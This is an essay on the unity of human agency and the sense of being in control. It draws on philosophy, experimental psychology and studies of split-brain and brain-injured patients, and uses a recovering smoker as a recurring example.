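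In their own experiment, 230 students chose between real money that day and a larger amount 28 days later. Some students saw one such choice at a time. Others saw two or three in a row, with the later ones starting after 35 or 70 days, and many of them could answer each one differently. The estimated share of choices that fitted exponential discounting was 29.5% for single choices and 73.7% for choices in a series.

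That is a large change in consistency, but it isn't clear that the students became more patient, because their estimated discount rates didn't fall. They also made all their choices in one sitting, whereas on Friday the smoker will have only one cigarette in front of her and will have to remember and imagine the rest of the series.

### A link made on purpose

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied a simpler way to bring a resolution to mind at the right moment. A goal intention specifies only what someone wants to achieve, such as "I want to stop smoking". An *implementation intention* adds when, where and how: "If my colleague offers me a cigarette, then I will say no and ask about her weekend." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that forming such a plan creates a strong link between a cue and a response, so that the situation controls the action. The colleague's offer prompts the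 refusal, and the woman doesn't have to deliberate or even remember Sunday evening.

Studies usually compare people who make such plans with people who have only the goal, and report the difference in standard deviations, written as d. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found an average d of 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a typical person with a plan does better than about 74% of those without one.

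Newer estimates are much smaller. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer. The average d was 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour, which puts the typical planner ahead of about 61% of non-planners. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. One correction for this reduced the overall average to 0.15, or about 56%, but another left it at 0.35, so the true figure is quite uncertain. Plans worked better when people put them in the if-then form, rehearsed them, and were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

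Even a small effect is awkward for associationists, who explain intentions by the links behind them, because here the intention comes before the link. The woman chooses a cue she expects to meet and a response that serves her goal, and connects them in one sentence before she has ever given that response to that cue. The link then works automatically, but it exists because she intended to stop. Hommel found that people who have prepared for a task respond automatically to a circle's position. There too the intention comes first, and the automatic response follows within minutes. With an if-then plan, the response can follow days later.

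The associationist can answer that making the plan is itself a pairing, because the woman imagines the packet and imagines refusing. Rehearsal makes plans more effective, which fits this answer. This may well be how the link forms, but it doesn't explain why she paired those two ideas out of everything she might have imagined that evening. The obvious explanation is her resolution. Her ability to make such plans may still come from association, in line with the origin claim. The small effects also suggest that if-then plans explain only a modest part of how resolutions last.

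### Does acting require being one agent?

Christine Korsgaard argues, most fully in *Self-Constitution* (2009), that nobody can act at all without unity over time. She starts from the difference between an act and a mere event in someone's body. If a craving simply moves the woman's hand, she hasn't produced the movement herself. For the act to be hers, she has to decide whether to follow the craving, so she can't be identical with whichever impulse is strongest.

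Korsgaard concludes that the woman must choose on a principle, for example that a craving is no reason to smoke. Korsgaard argues that this principle must also cover other occasions like this one, at least until the woman finds a good reason to change it. If it applied only to the present moment, the woman would endorse one impulse now and another a minute later, and nothing would distinguish her from the series of impulses. By choosing on a principle that covers other occasions, the woman makes herself into one agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. Like Plato, Korsgaard compares a person to a city, which acts only when its constitution makes what some of its citizens do count as something the city does.

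This answers Hume, whose bundle theory could not distinguish an action, such as a refusal, from a hiccup. It also explains why a person can't leave her conflicts unresolved, since she has one body and has to do something with it. But the argument seems to imply that the woman doesn't act when she gives in on Thursday against her principle, and surely she does. Korsgaard replies that action comes in degrees and that a lapse is a defective action, much as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. That is reasonable, but it means that a rather scattered agent can also act, though less well.

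David Enoch raised another objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right about what agency requires, people could still ask why they should be agents rather than "shmagents", who do much the same things without meeting the requirement. Enoch was arguing against attempts to derive moral norms from the nature of action, and Korsgaard's defenders reply that only an agent can even ask for a reason. But his objection also bears on what unifies people's intentions, because a definition of action can't establish that human beings have whatever integrates an agent. If their behaviour came from separate learned associations, we might have to conclude that they act less often than they think.

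Elijah Millgram denies that unity over a whole life is desirable. He argues, notably in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), for *segmented agency*, in which an agent's life is divided into segments that are each fairly unified. He says people are specialists who can move from one niche to another, and each niche has its own goals and standards for what counts as a good reason. A soldier who becomes a painter does better to leave much of the soldier's outlook behind. If she kept the same policies all her life, she would judge her paintings by a soldier's standards, such as punctuality. A segmented agent can adapt to a life that it couldn't have planned in advance.

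In *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents* (2012), Matthew Mosdell, who wrote his dissertation under Millgram, defends a related view. He argues that people have to act in ways that no single theory of rational agency can represent. Every model distorts something, as a cardboard model of DNA does, so understanding a complex thing takes several models that may not fit together. He includes Plato's city among the models that can mislead us, because a person isn't made of smaller people, which is a useful warning to Korsgaard. But DNA is one molecule however many models chemists need, so the lack of a unified theory isn't evidence that the agent is divided.

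Millgram's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns how people live. It counts against requiring one set of policies to govern a whole life. But Korsgaard's argument requires only that a principle last until there is a good reason to drop it, and a new career might provide one. The disagreement is sharpest over commitments that are meant to survive every such change. The smoker resolved never to smoke again, whatever she became. If she retrains as a painter at fifty, she may have good reason to drop her old views about punctuality, but smoking will still be bad for her lungs.

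## Where the feeling of being in control comes from

On Korsgaard's account, a refusal belongs to the woman because she chose it on a principle. But when she shakes her head on Wednesday, she feels that she is the one refusing without having to work it out. Psychologists have several theories of what produces this sense of agency, and most now think the brain assembles it from a number of clues and sometimes gets it wrong. This doesn't by itself show that control also lacks unity, or that the single will exists only in the feeling.

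### Predicting one's own movements

The *comparator model* began as a theory of how the brain controls movement, and Chris Frith and others extended it to the sense of agency. Suppose the woman reaches for a packet of gum. Her goal sets a desired state in which her fingers are on the packet, and her motor system sends a command to the muscles. As her arm moves, her eyes, skin and joints supply feedback about its position. If the arm is not yet where it should be, the system sends a corrected command.

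*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a system that worked only in this way would respond slowly to errors, so the model adds a prediction. When the command goes to the muscles, a copy of it (the *efference copy*) goes to an internal model of the body, which predicts the feedback from the movement. The brain then compares this prediction with the actual feedback. If they match, she experiences the movement as her own. If someone bumps her elbow, they don't match, and she experiences the movement as something that happened to her. The full model contains three comparisons, all of which help control or improve movement, but according to *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* only one of them also produces the sense of agency.

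The model helps explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is moving their limbs. In 1989 Frith and Done found that patients with such experiences were worse than other patients at correcting their errors in a video game when they couldn't see the results of their movements. Faulty predictions would account for both the feeling and the difficulty correcting errors.

Other cases fit the model less well. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, discuss amputees who feel that they can move a missing limb, although the limb sends no feedback. They also describe an experiment in which people looked in a mirror while someone standing behind them reached forward, so that the other person's arms looked like their own. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance reported some agency over it, although they had sent no command.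 Braun and colleagues say the model's defenders can explain such cases one at a time, for instance by supposing that the brain simulates feedback from the missing limb. But if defenders can always add simulated feedback, it's hard to see what would count against the model.

The most striking exceptions come from seven patients whose brains Desmurget and colleagues stimulated during surgery. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, report that stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel that they intended to move. A stronger current made them believe they had moved, although the researchers detected no movement. Stimulating a premotor area further forward made them move without noticing. During parietal stimulation, the brain had no movement to compare with a prediction. However, the patients couldn't see their bodies, and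 sight might have corrected both mistakes.

### Inferring that a thought caused the act

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, start from Hume's definition of the will as an impression. On their theory, people infer that their thoughts cause their acts much as they infer that one billiard ball moves another. If someone repeatedly thought that a branch was about to move on a windless day, and then saw it move each time, she would start to feel that she was moving it. According to Wegner and Wheatley, we are in the same position with our own arms and legs.

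They propose three conditions for the feeling of being in control. The thought must come shortly before the act (*priority*) and fit it (*consistency*), and the act must have no other apparent cause (*exclusivity*). All three are met on Wednesday, when the woman thinks "no, thanks" and then her head shakes with nobody holding it. As in Kamin's blocking experiments, one possible cause gets less credit when another is available.

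Under the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley estimate that a thought can produce the feeling of will only if it occurs within a few seconds of the act, or at most about 30. A plan made on Sunday is far too early unless it comes to mind again. They point out that an if-then plan of Gollwitzer's kind may therefore trigger an act with no feeling of will. So the woman's resolution could control her refusals very reliably even if she hardly feels that she is refusing.

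### The "I Spy" experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition on 51 students. Each student sat opposite a second person who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys. Every 30 seconds or so, music in the student's headphones signalled that it was time to stop. After each stop, the student made a mark on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

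The headphones also played words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the accomplice received secret instructions to stop on a particular toy, such as the swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The students gave these forced stops an average score of 52, compared with 56 on the trials where the accomplice let the student choose. Scores for forced stops were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards, as the priority condition predicts. This difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

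Wegner and Wheatley used the free trials to check whether students had helped to steer the cursor towards the toys they heard named. The cursor stopped on average 7.60 cm from a toy when the student had just heard it named, and 7.83 cm from it when the word named something not in the picture, which is no real difference. But students said afterwards that they had often looked for the named toys. A student who is looking for the swan when the cursor lands on it may have wanted to stop there, and her score could partly reflect that wish.

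The data were also limited. The accomplice couldn't always force the stop in time, so each timing had usable scores from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable scores for all four timings. The score of 56 for stops that students were free to make suggests that they weren't very sure of their authorship even then. The illusion arose when two people were moving one board and neither could easily tell who was doing what.

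Moore and Fletcher report that later studies replicated and extended this effect. In one that Braun and colleagues describe, people pressed a key to stop a square that was racing around a grid, and then saw where it had supposedly stopped. The experimenters had usually fixed the position beforehand. People felt more control over where the square stopped if that position had flashed up just before they pressed the key, even when the flash was too brief to notice. *Everyday magical powers* (2006) reports that people watching someone shoot baskets were more likely to think they had influenced his success if they had first pictured him succeeding.

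People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Fuller asked students to answer yes-or-no questions for a partner by sensing the partner's tiny finger movements and pressing the "yes" or "no" key. The partner never heard the questions. The students answered 87% of them correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, yet they gave the partner 37% of the credit.

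Wegner and Wheatley's theory, like the comparator model, has trouble explaining why the patients believed they had moved when their parietal cortex was stimulated. They had not moved, so there was no act for a thought to have caused.

### Weighing the evidence

Moore and Fletcher combine the two theories. They propose that the brain works out whether a person did something in the same way it works out how large an object is. People who can both see and touch an object combine the two estimates of its size and give more weight to the more reliable one, so touch counts for more when experimenters blur the view.

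A cue's reliability is the inverse of its variance, which measures how much the cue would fluctuate if the same situation occurred repeatedly. With two cues, the weight of the first is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances. Suppose 1 means "certainly me" and 0 means "certainly not me". As the woman shakes her head, signals from her motor system give an estimate of 0.9 with a variance of 0.04. The situation gives only 0.4, with a variance of 0.16, because her friend has just nudged her and whispered "say no". The reliabilities are 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/0.16 = 6.25, so the motor cue gets a weight of 25/31.25 = 0.8 and the situational cue gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Its variance is 1/31.25 = 0.032, which is lower than that of either cue alone.

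If the motor signals are much noisier, the same two estimates lead to a different result:

| Motor signals | Motor cue (0.9) | Situational cue (0.4) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Variance 0.04, weight 0.8 | Variance 0.16, weight 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Noisy | Variance 0.64, weight 0.2 | Variance 0.16, weight 0.8 | 0.50 |

Expectations can also enter the calculation. A woman convinced that she never decides anything for herself would reach a lower estimate from the same two cues.

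This explains why the "I Spy" illusion occurs when two people share a board. The motor signals then give little information about who stopped it, so a word in the headphones can have a large influence. Moore, Wegner and Haggard found in 2009 that hearing an outcome named in advance affected people's sense of agency much more when they weren't controlling the movement themselves. The theory could also explain why the patients believed they had moved, if a strong enough feeling of intention can outweigh the lack of any other cue.

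Moore and Fletcher admit that the evidence is indirect. A proper test would vary the reliability of two cues separately and check whether their weights change as the formula predicts. Braun and colleagues add that nobody has specified how many cues there are, which makes the theory hard to refute because one can always propose another cue to explain a result that doesn't fit. The illusions are good evidence that the brain weighs several sources, but not that it follows this formula.

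### Feeling it and judging it

The woman concludes from a colleague's remark that she has just waved away a packet, but she didn't feel herself doing it. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues distinguish the *feeling of agency*, a faint background experience that depends mainly on motor signals, from the *judgment of agency*, a belief about who did something. The judgment can draw on anything the person knows. For example, someone may conclude that she must have closed a window because nobody else was in the room. As of 2018, Braun and colleagues knew of only one experiment on how the two levels interact, and it found that they could diverge.

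Both theories so far concern what happens around or after a movement, but how easily people choose the movement also affects their feeling of control. *From action intentions to action effects* describes experiments in which people pressed a left or right key according to an arrow. Just before that arrow appeared, another flashed too briefly for them to notice. When the hidden arrow pointed the opposite way, the choice was harder and people felt less control over what their key press produced, even though the outcome was just as predictable.

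Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, used a game to test whether people feel more in control when choosing is easier. In their first experiment, 23 students moved a box with a mouse to catch falling Xs and avoid Os, and after 30 seconds rated their control from 0 to 100%. In some rounds visual noise made the letters harder to see, and in some the box didn't follow the mouse accurately. When the box moved properly, the noise lowered the ratings by about 9 points. The inaccurate box lowered them by about 50 points overall, and adding noise then made little difference. The effect of the noise remained after accounting for how well students thought they had played. Two further experiments made the choice harder in other ways, and across all three the ease of choosing had a small but reliable effect.

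This matters for the unity of the woman's intentions because a conflict between two tendencies could itself reduce her feeling of control. If so, she should feel less in control when she badly wants the cigarette. Wegner and Wheatley suggest instead that the feeling of will may be especially strong when a thought seems to override an urge. Both could be true, since feeling that she has made an effort is different from feeling that the outcome depends on her.

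### Does a shorter interval measure agency?

Ratings depend on how people interpret the question, so researchers have looked for an indirect measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported *intentional binding*, in which an act and its result seem closer together in time than they are. *Decoding time from space* describes the procedure, in which people watch a pointer go round a clock and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some trials the press or the tone occurs alone. In others, the press produces the tone about 250 milliseconds later, and people place the press later and the tone earlier than when each occurs alone. In a hypothetical case where the press shifts 20 milliseconds later and the tone 50 milliseconds earlier, the 250-millisecond interval would seem to last 180 milliseconds.

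Haggard and colleagues found less binding when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the muscles contract, so many researchers adopted binding as a measure of the feeling of agency. Others suspect it reflects only the belief that one event caused another, whoever was responsible. Suzuki and colleagues (2019) tested this in virtual reality, where people pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. The interval between the press and a tone seemed equally short whether they or the virtual hand pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

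Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, couldn't reproduce this. They suspected that people's guesses in the original had drifted towards the middle of the range and hidden a difference, so they grouped the intervals by length. Their 26 participants estimated the interval at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. But in a second experiment, which mixed the lengths as the original had, participants still gave shorter estimates when they pressed the button, so the order of the intervals probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A direct replication also failed to reproduce the original result.

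In *How aging shapes our sense of agency* (Mariano, Kuster and colleagues, 2024), 60 people either pressed a button to light a bulb or let an experimenter push their finger down on it. Younger people's agency ratings and binding were both strongest when the bulb lit after 200 milliseconds rather than 400 or 600. Neither measure changed with the delay in the older group, whose average age was about 60. This fits the view that binding tracks agency, since a finger on the button lit the bulb in both conditions. However, people who press the button themselves also know when the press is coming, which might affect their sense of time.

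Other findings count against treating binding as a measure of agency. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although learning gives them more control. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a participant whose brain signals triggered electrical stimulation of the hand muscles. The participant's intention and movement seemed closer together in time when both occurred than when the researchers removed one of them. But removing the intention didn't change when the following tone seemed to occur. *The sense of agency in near and far space* calls it a misinterpretation to say that binding measures an implicit sense of agency. Voluntary action seems to strengthen binding, but that doesn't make binding a measure of how much control someone feels.

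### Giving reasons for someone else's choice

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

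Moore and Fletcher suggest that the photograph in a person's hand is a strong enough cue to outweigh any inner trace of the choice. They predict that people would notice more swaps if the inner trace were stronger. Some patients do something similar after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. Researchers have also adapted the idea to language models by inserting words the model didn't produce.

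People's explanations are therefore poor evidence of what made them choose. The woman might sincerely say that she refused the cigarette because she disliked the brand, when her resolution made her refuse. But choice blindness doesn't show that the original choice was haphazard. A person could have a stable preference for one face and still be bad at remembering which photograph she picked. To find out whether her preference was stable, an experimenter would have to offer her the same pair again and see whether she chose the same face.

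### From the feeling to the will

There is good evidence that the brain assembles the sense of agency from several cues, and that the result can be wrong. To conclude from this that control itself isn't unified, one must also assume that whatever produces the feeling has the same structure as whatever produces the act. Without that assumption, the argument is like inferring that a cup has two sizes because people estimate its size by both sight and touch.

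Wegner and Wheatley's theory doesn't support this premise. They hold that the process that interprets our acts is fundamentally separate from the one that causes them. If that is right, we can learn little about how the causal process is organised from mistakes in interpretation. In the "I Spy" experiment, the students misjudged stops that another person had made, so their mistakes aren't evidence of how they controlled their own movements. Wegner and Wheatley also mention a mental system that brings thoughts of an action to mind and keeps them coordinated with the action. Anyone making the operation claim would have to explain that coordination by separate links.

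The premise is more plausible if the comparator model is right, because the same predictions would then guide movement and help produce the feeling. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* also suggests that some of the same brain circuits may be involved in both. But this version of the premise supports the other side, at least for single movements, because a system that sends a command, predicts its effects and corrects errors against a goal already integrates several things. Such a system starts from a goal, though, so it doesn't show whether the woman's goals fit together. She could feel fully in control both when she refuses a cigarette on Wednesday and when she books a train to the cabin where she means to smoke.

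The illusions do defeat one argument for a unified will, that there must be a single author because it feels as if there is one. People can feel responsible for a stop that someone else made, and can feel that a partner supplied answers they came up with themselves.

The feeling of being in control might still help someone keep a resolution. On Ainslie's account, the woman keeps hers partly because she treats each refusal as evidence of what she will do next time. A refusal that feels like her own is better evidence than one she puts down to her friend's nudge. If she takes too much credit for refusing on Wednesday, she may expect more of herself on Friday and find it easier to refuse again. Testing this speculation would take weeks of following people who are trying to quit.

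## What divided and injured brains show

In healthy people, the drive to act, the control of the act and the feeling of control nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell how far they depend on one another. Surgery and brain damage sometimes separate them. Since about 1940, surgeons have treated some severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves (hemispheres) of the brain. This operation, a callosotomy, keeps seizures from spreading. It also leaves few connections between the hemispheres, though each can still process visual information and move a hand.

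### Two hemispheres, two answers

What a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left hemisphere. The right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used this layout to give information to one hemisphere at a time. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When an object appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick it out from several others with their left hand.

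*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why. In another test, experimenters flashed a digit on his left. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he reached the right number. This looks like two agents talking to each other, but perhaps a single agent knew the digit, had trouble saying it, and used the guesses to find the word.

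The hemispheres also fail to combine what they know. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", while the left hand draws a fire. Neither response combines the words into "hot dog". The hemispheres are in much the same position as James's twelve men, who each knew one word of a sentence.

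Gazzaniga was struck by how patients explained acts that the right hemisphere had begun. In his best-known case, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere received a snowy scene. Asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He then explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an *interpreter* in the left hemisphere, a process that constructs a plausible reason from the information available there.

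Bekir and colleagues saw something similar in a patient they call TJ. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks using her right hand, she couldn't even form a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly. This evidence is anecdotal, since she attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

In the choice blindness experiments, people with intact brains also justified choices they never made, so the operation probably exposes the interpreter rather than creating it. Such explanations can make a person's acts seem to come from one set of reasons when they don't. But the man with the shovel made two sensible choices before he explained either.

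### Divided sight, shared responses

In everyday life, these patients don't seem like two agents. They behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged, though nobody has systematically observed them outside the laboratory in much detail.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported laboratory results that also seemed to favour a single agent. According to de Haan and colleagues, a patient could report whether and where something had appeared, anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or in words. His sight was still divided, since he was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left and to names when they appeared on the right. But he did equally well answering with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

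Other researchers have proposed ways in which two separate systems could produce this result:

- Connections deeper in the brain, which the surgeons leave intact, may carry simple information such as an object's location.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm, which might be enough for pointing.
- The hemispheres may signal to each other through the body, which researchers call *cross-cueing*. For example, a tiny eye movement started by one hemisphere could tell the other where the object was.

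Patients have usually had years to learn such cues before anyone tests them. The hemispheres could then coordinate their responses without deciding anything together, like the men pulling the cart.

The classic reports may also have overstated how complete the division is. A patient who said he saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that he couldn't identify what was there. And patients can tell whether two line segments, one on each side, would join up if extended, although most can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

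### How few fibres are enough

Bekir and colleagues tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and a fourth, BT, who still had about one centimetre of it at the back. That part mainly connects the visual areas, so they expected BT to do well only on visual tests. In one touch test, they touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, patients named objects they were holding. The scores were as follows.

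| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Naming, right hand | Naming, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection on any test. This fits the brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, where Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, even only a centimetre, but not after a complete cut. All four patients in the table still had their deeper connections, so those alone don't seem to be enough to keep the hemispheres coordinated.

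BT may not have been unified all along. Researchers tested him about six years after surgery, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant had selective deficits when tested within months. His brain may have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres. A slightly smaller remnant might also not have been enough, if integration collapses below some threshold instead of declining fibre by fibre.

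Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto's claim that responding stays unified. Their touch test supports them, because TJ could locate a touch perfectly with the hand that felt it and hardly at all with the other. But their visual test didn't repeat Pinto's experiment, because it asked patients to say how many fingers they saw, not to show with either hand where something was. Some of the samples are also very small. Bekir and colleagues counted NR's three correct names out of five as a failure, although someone guessing among five objects would do that well only about 6% of the time.

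### A hand that acts by itself

A patient with an *anarchic hand*, also called an alien hand or alien limb, has a hand that performs organised actions she says she didn't intend. The condition can appear soon after a callosotomy, after a stroke, or in degenerative diseases. According to *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, the hand may grasp nearby objects, interfere with what the other hand is doing, or push the other hand aside. Patients may be surprised or frustrated, and some deny that the limb is theirs. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who have decided what to wear and find one hand reaching for something else. They experience this as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second personality taking control.

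A smoker's hand can move towards her pocket without her deciding to move it, but she recognises the movement as her own bad habit and can stop it. If she had an anarchic hand, she might say "no, thanks" to a cigarette and watch the hand take it anyway.

A hand that grasps whatever is near it seems to be driven by learned links alone, which suggests that something normally restrains those links. The restraint may come from a frontal network that includes the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *The medial frontal-prefrontal network for altered awareness and control of action* connects this network with choosing actions when neither the surroundings nor a learned cue determines what to do. If the network fails, cues might control the hand. That would be some evidence against the operation claim, although an associationist could reply that the damage has removed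 inhibitory links.

Brain scans don't settle the matter. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, found that one patient's unwanted movements involved much the same brain areas as her voluntary movements of the same hand, plus an area in the right frontal lobe. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* calls the results of the few such studies contradictory.

### Losing the drive to act

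In *akinetic mutism*, by contrast, a patient is awake and not paralysed but hardly moves or speaks, because they lack the motivation. Abulia is a milder form, which Ribot described in people who said they would act and then didn't.

Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of free will*, compared the two kinds of disorder. They collected published cases caused by strokes, 28 of akinetic mutism or abulia and 50 of alien limb. In both groups the damage was in many different places. Only 21% of the patients with akinetic mutism or abulia had damage in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the frontal lobes that researchers associate with motivation.

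Darby's team therefore used *lesion network mapping*, which looks for regions connected to the damaged ones. They traced each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity rose or fell with activity at that site. Finally, they overlaid the patients' maps. All 28 lesions that impaired the drive to act were connected to the anterior cingulate. Of the 50 that caused an alien limb, 45 were connected to the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that earlier studies had linked to the sense of agency.

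Darby and colleagues also compared these lesions with others that caused similar physical problems. Some of the comparison lesions weakened one side of the body but left the urge to move intact. Others caused *hemichorea*, involuntary movements on one side for which patients still feel responsible. The lesions that caused disorders of drive and agency had stronger connections to the cingulate and the precuneus. Darby and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with hemichorea could be interpreted the opposite way, since a patient who feels responsible for an involuntary movement might be the one whose sense of agency is faulty.

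If the two networks are real, the drive to act and the sense of having acted depend on partly separate systems, so what feels like one will has at least two parts that can fail separately. But Darby and colleagues compared each disorder with its own control group, not directly with the other disorder. They also examined 16 sites where brain stimulation had altered volition or agency, and 15 belonged to a single network that closely matched their two networks combined. The two systems may therefore be less separate than they appear on the two maps.

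### Do the maps mean anything?

A more serious objection comes from van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method gives much the same map for almost any disorder. The method in effect uses a huge table of connections in healthy brains, in which each row lists how strongly one region is connected to all the others. Each lesion selects one or a few rows, and the method adds up the selected rows. If the lesions are widely scattered, the total resembles the total for the whole table, much as a random sample of voters resembles the electorate. The map then describes the healthy brains more than the disorder.

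Van den Heuvel's team took published lesions that had disrupted agency and shuffled their locations 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original map. With completely random locations, the median correlation was 0.84.

Michael Fox, a co-author of Darby's who helped develop the method, and Shan Siddiqi reply that proper studies also test whether a map is specific to the disorder, as Darby's did with the other lesions. Van den Heuvel doubts that such tests can fix a method that always uses the same table. His team found that 70 of 78 published maps did not differ significantly from maps made with random lesions. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (April 2026) reported that the dispute was still open and that one outside researcher thought the truth lay somewhere between the two sides.

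The location of the two networks is therefore uncertain, but doctors can still distinguish the disorders by observing that one patient hardly acts and another disowns what her hand does. Akinetic mutism also suggests that many different acts need a shared source of drive. This is a limited kind of unity, because the same source could power the smoker's resolution and her trip to the cabin equally well.

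### How many agents?

According to the two-agent reading of the split-brain experiments, each hemisphere perceives, wants and decides for itself. If so, the hemispheres should sometimes choose differently when both are free to choose. Patients would still seem ordinary, because the two agents share a body, a past and many cues.

Another reading is that the patient is one agent with poor internal communication, whose experience might be like a film with the sound out of sync. If so, she should make one decision at a time and be able to carry it out with either hand, even when her perception is divided. Pinto's results fit this prediction better than TJ's failure to locate touches with her other hand does.

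Unity might also come in degrees. Tim Bayne defines consciousness as unified when all the experiences in a system belong to one subject, which seems to make unity all or nothing. Elizabeth Schechter has explored the possibility that two agents share some experiences and decisions but not others. Both philosophers co-wrote de Haan's review. Schechter's possibility predicts different results for different tasks and patients, which is what researchers have found. But unless its proponents specify in advance which decisions the hemispheres will share, it will fit any result.

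De Haan and colleagues propose a direct test in which a patient chooses one of four options and indicates the choice by imagining a certain activity, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents should not consistently agree, but the test needs to correct for shared habits. If each hemisphere chose at random, they would agree 25% of the time. If both had learned, from years in the same head, to pick the same favourite 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, they would agree in 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of trials without communicating. Only agreement beyond that level would suggest a shared decision.

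An associative account makes many of the same predictions. Cutting the fibres that carry learned links should leave each hemisphere with its own responses, as on the two-agent reading. Links that remain or form later should restore coordination for some tasks but not others, as expected if unity comes in degrees. But a plan also needs fibres to reach the hand, so cutting them would disrupt planning as well as learned links. The experiments therefore reveal more about how much communication unity requires than about whether the hemispheres communicate associations.

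A test of the operation claim would have to give the patient new information. If surgeons had separated the smoker's hemispheres a month after her resolution, both hemispheres would already have learned to refuse cigarettes, so both hands might go on refusing them for years without any communication between the hemispheres. A more informative test would repeat the experiment with diamonds and gold bars, and show only her right hemisphere that gold now loses money. If her left hand stopped working for gold at once while her right hand continued, each hemisphere would seem to be weighing outcomes separately. If both hands stopped, and the experimenters had ruled out cross-cueing, the news would seem to have affected an evaluation that the two hemispheres share.

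## How to tell a common cause from a summary of habits

Two hemispheres that have learned the same habits can produce consistent behaviour without communicating, and so can two dispositions in an undamaged brain. Suppose the woman who stopped smoking also runs before work and pays her bills on time, and her friends call her disciplined. Discipline may be a state in her that is the common cause of all three behaviours. Or it may be only her friends' summary of habits she learned separately, from a doctor, a running club and a father who hated debt. Her behaviour would look equally consistent in either case.

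Psychologists first met this problem when they studied intelligence, and the mathematics they developed also applies to honesty and self-control.

### Spearman's single factor

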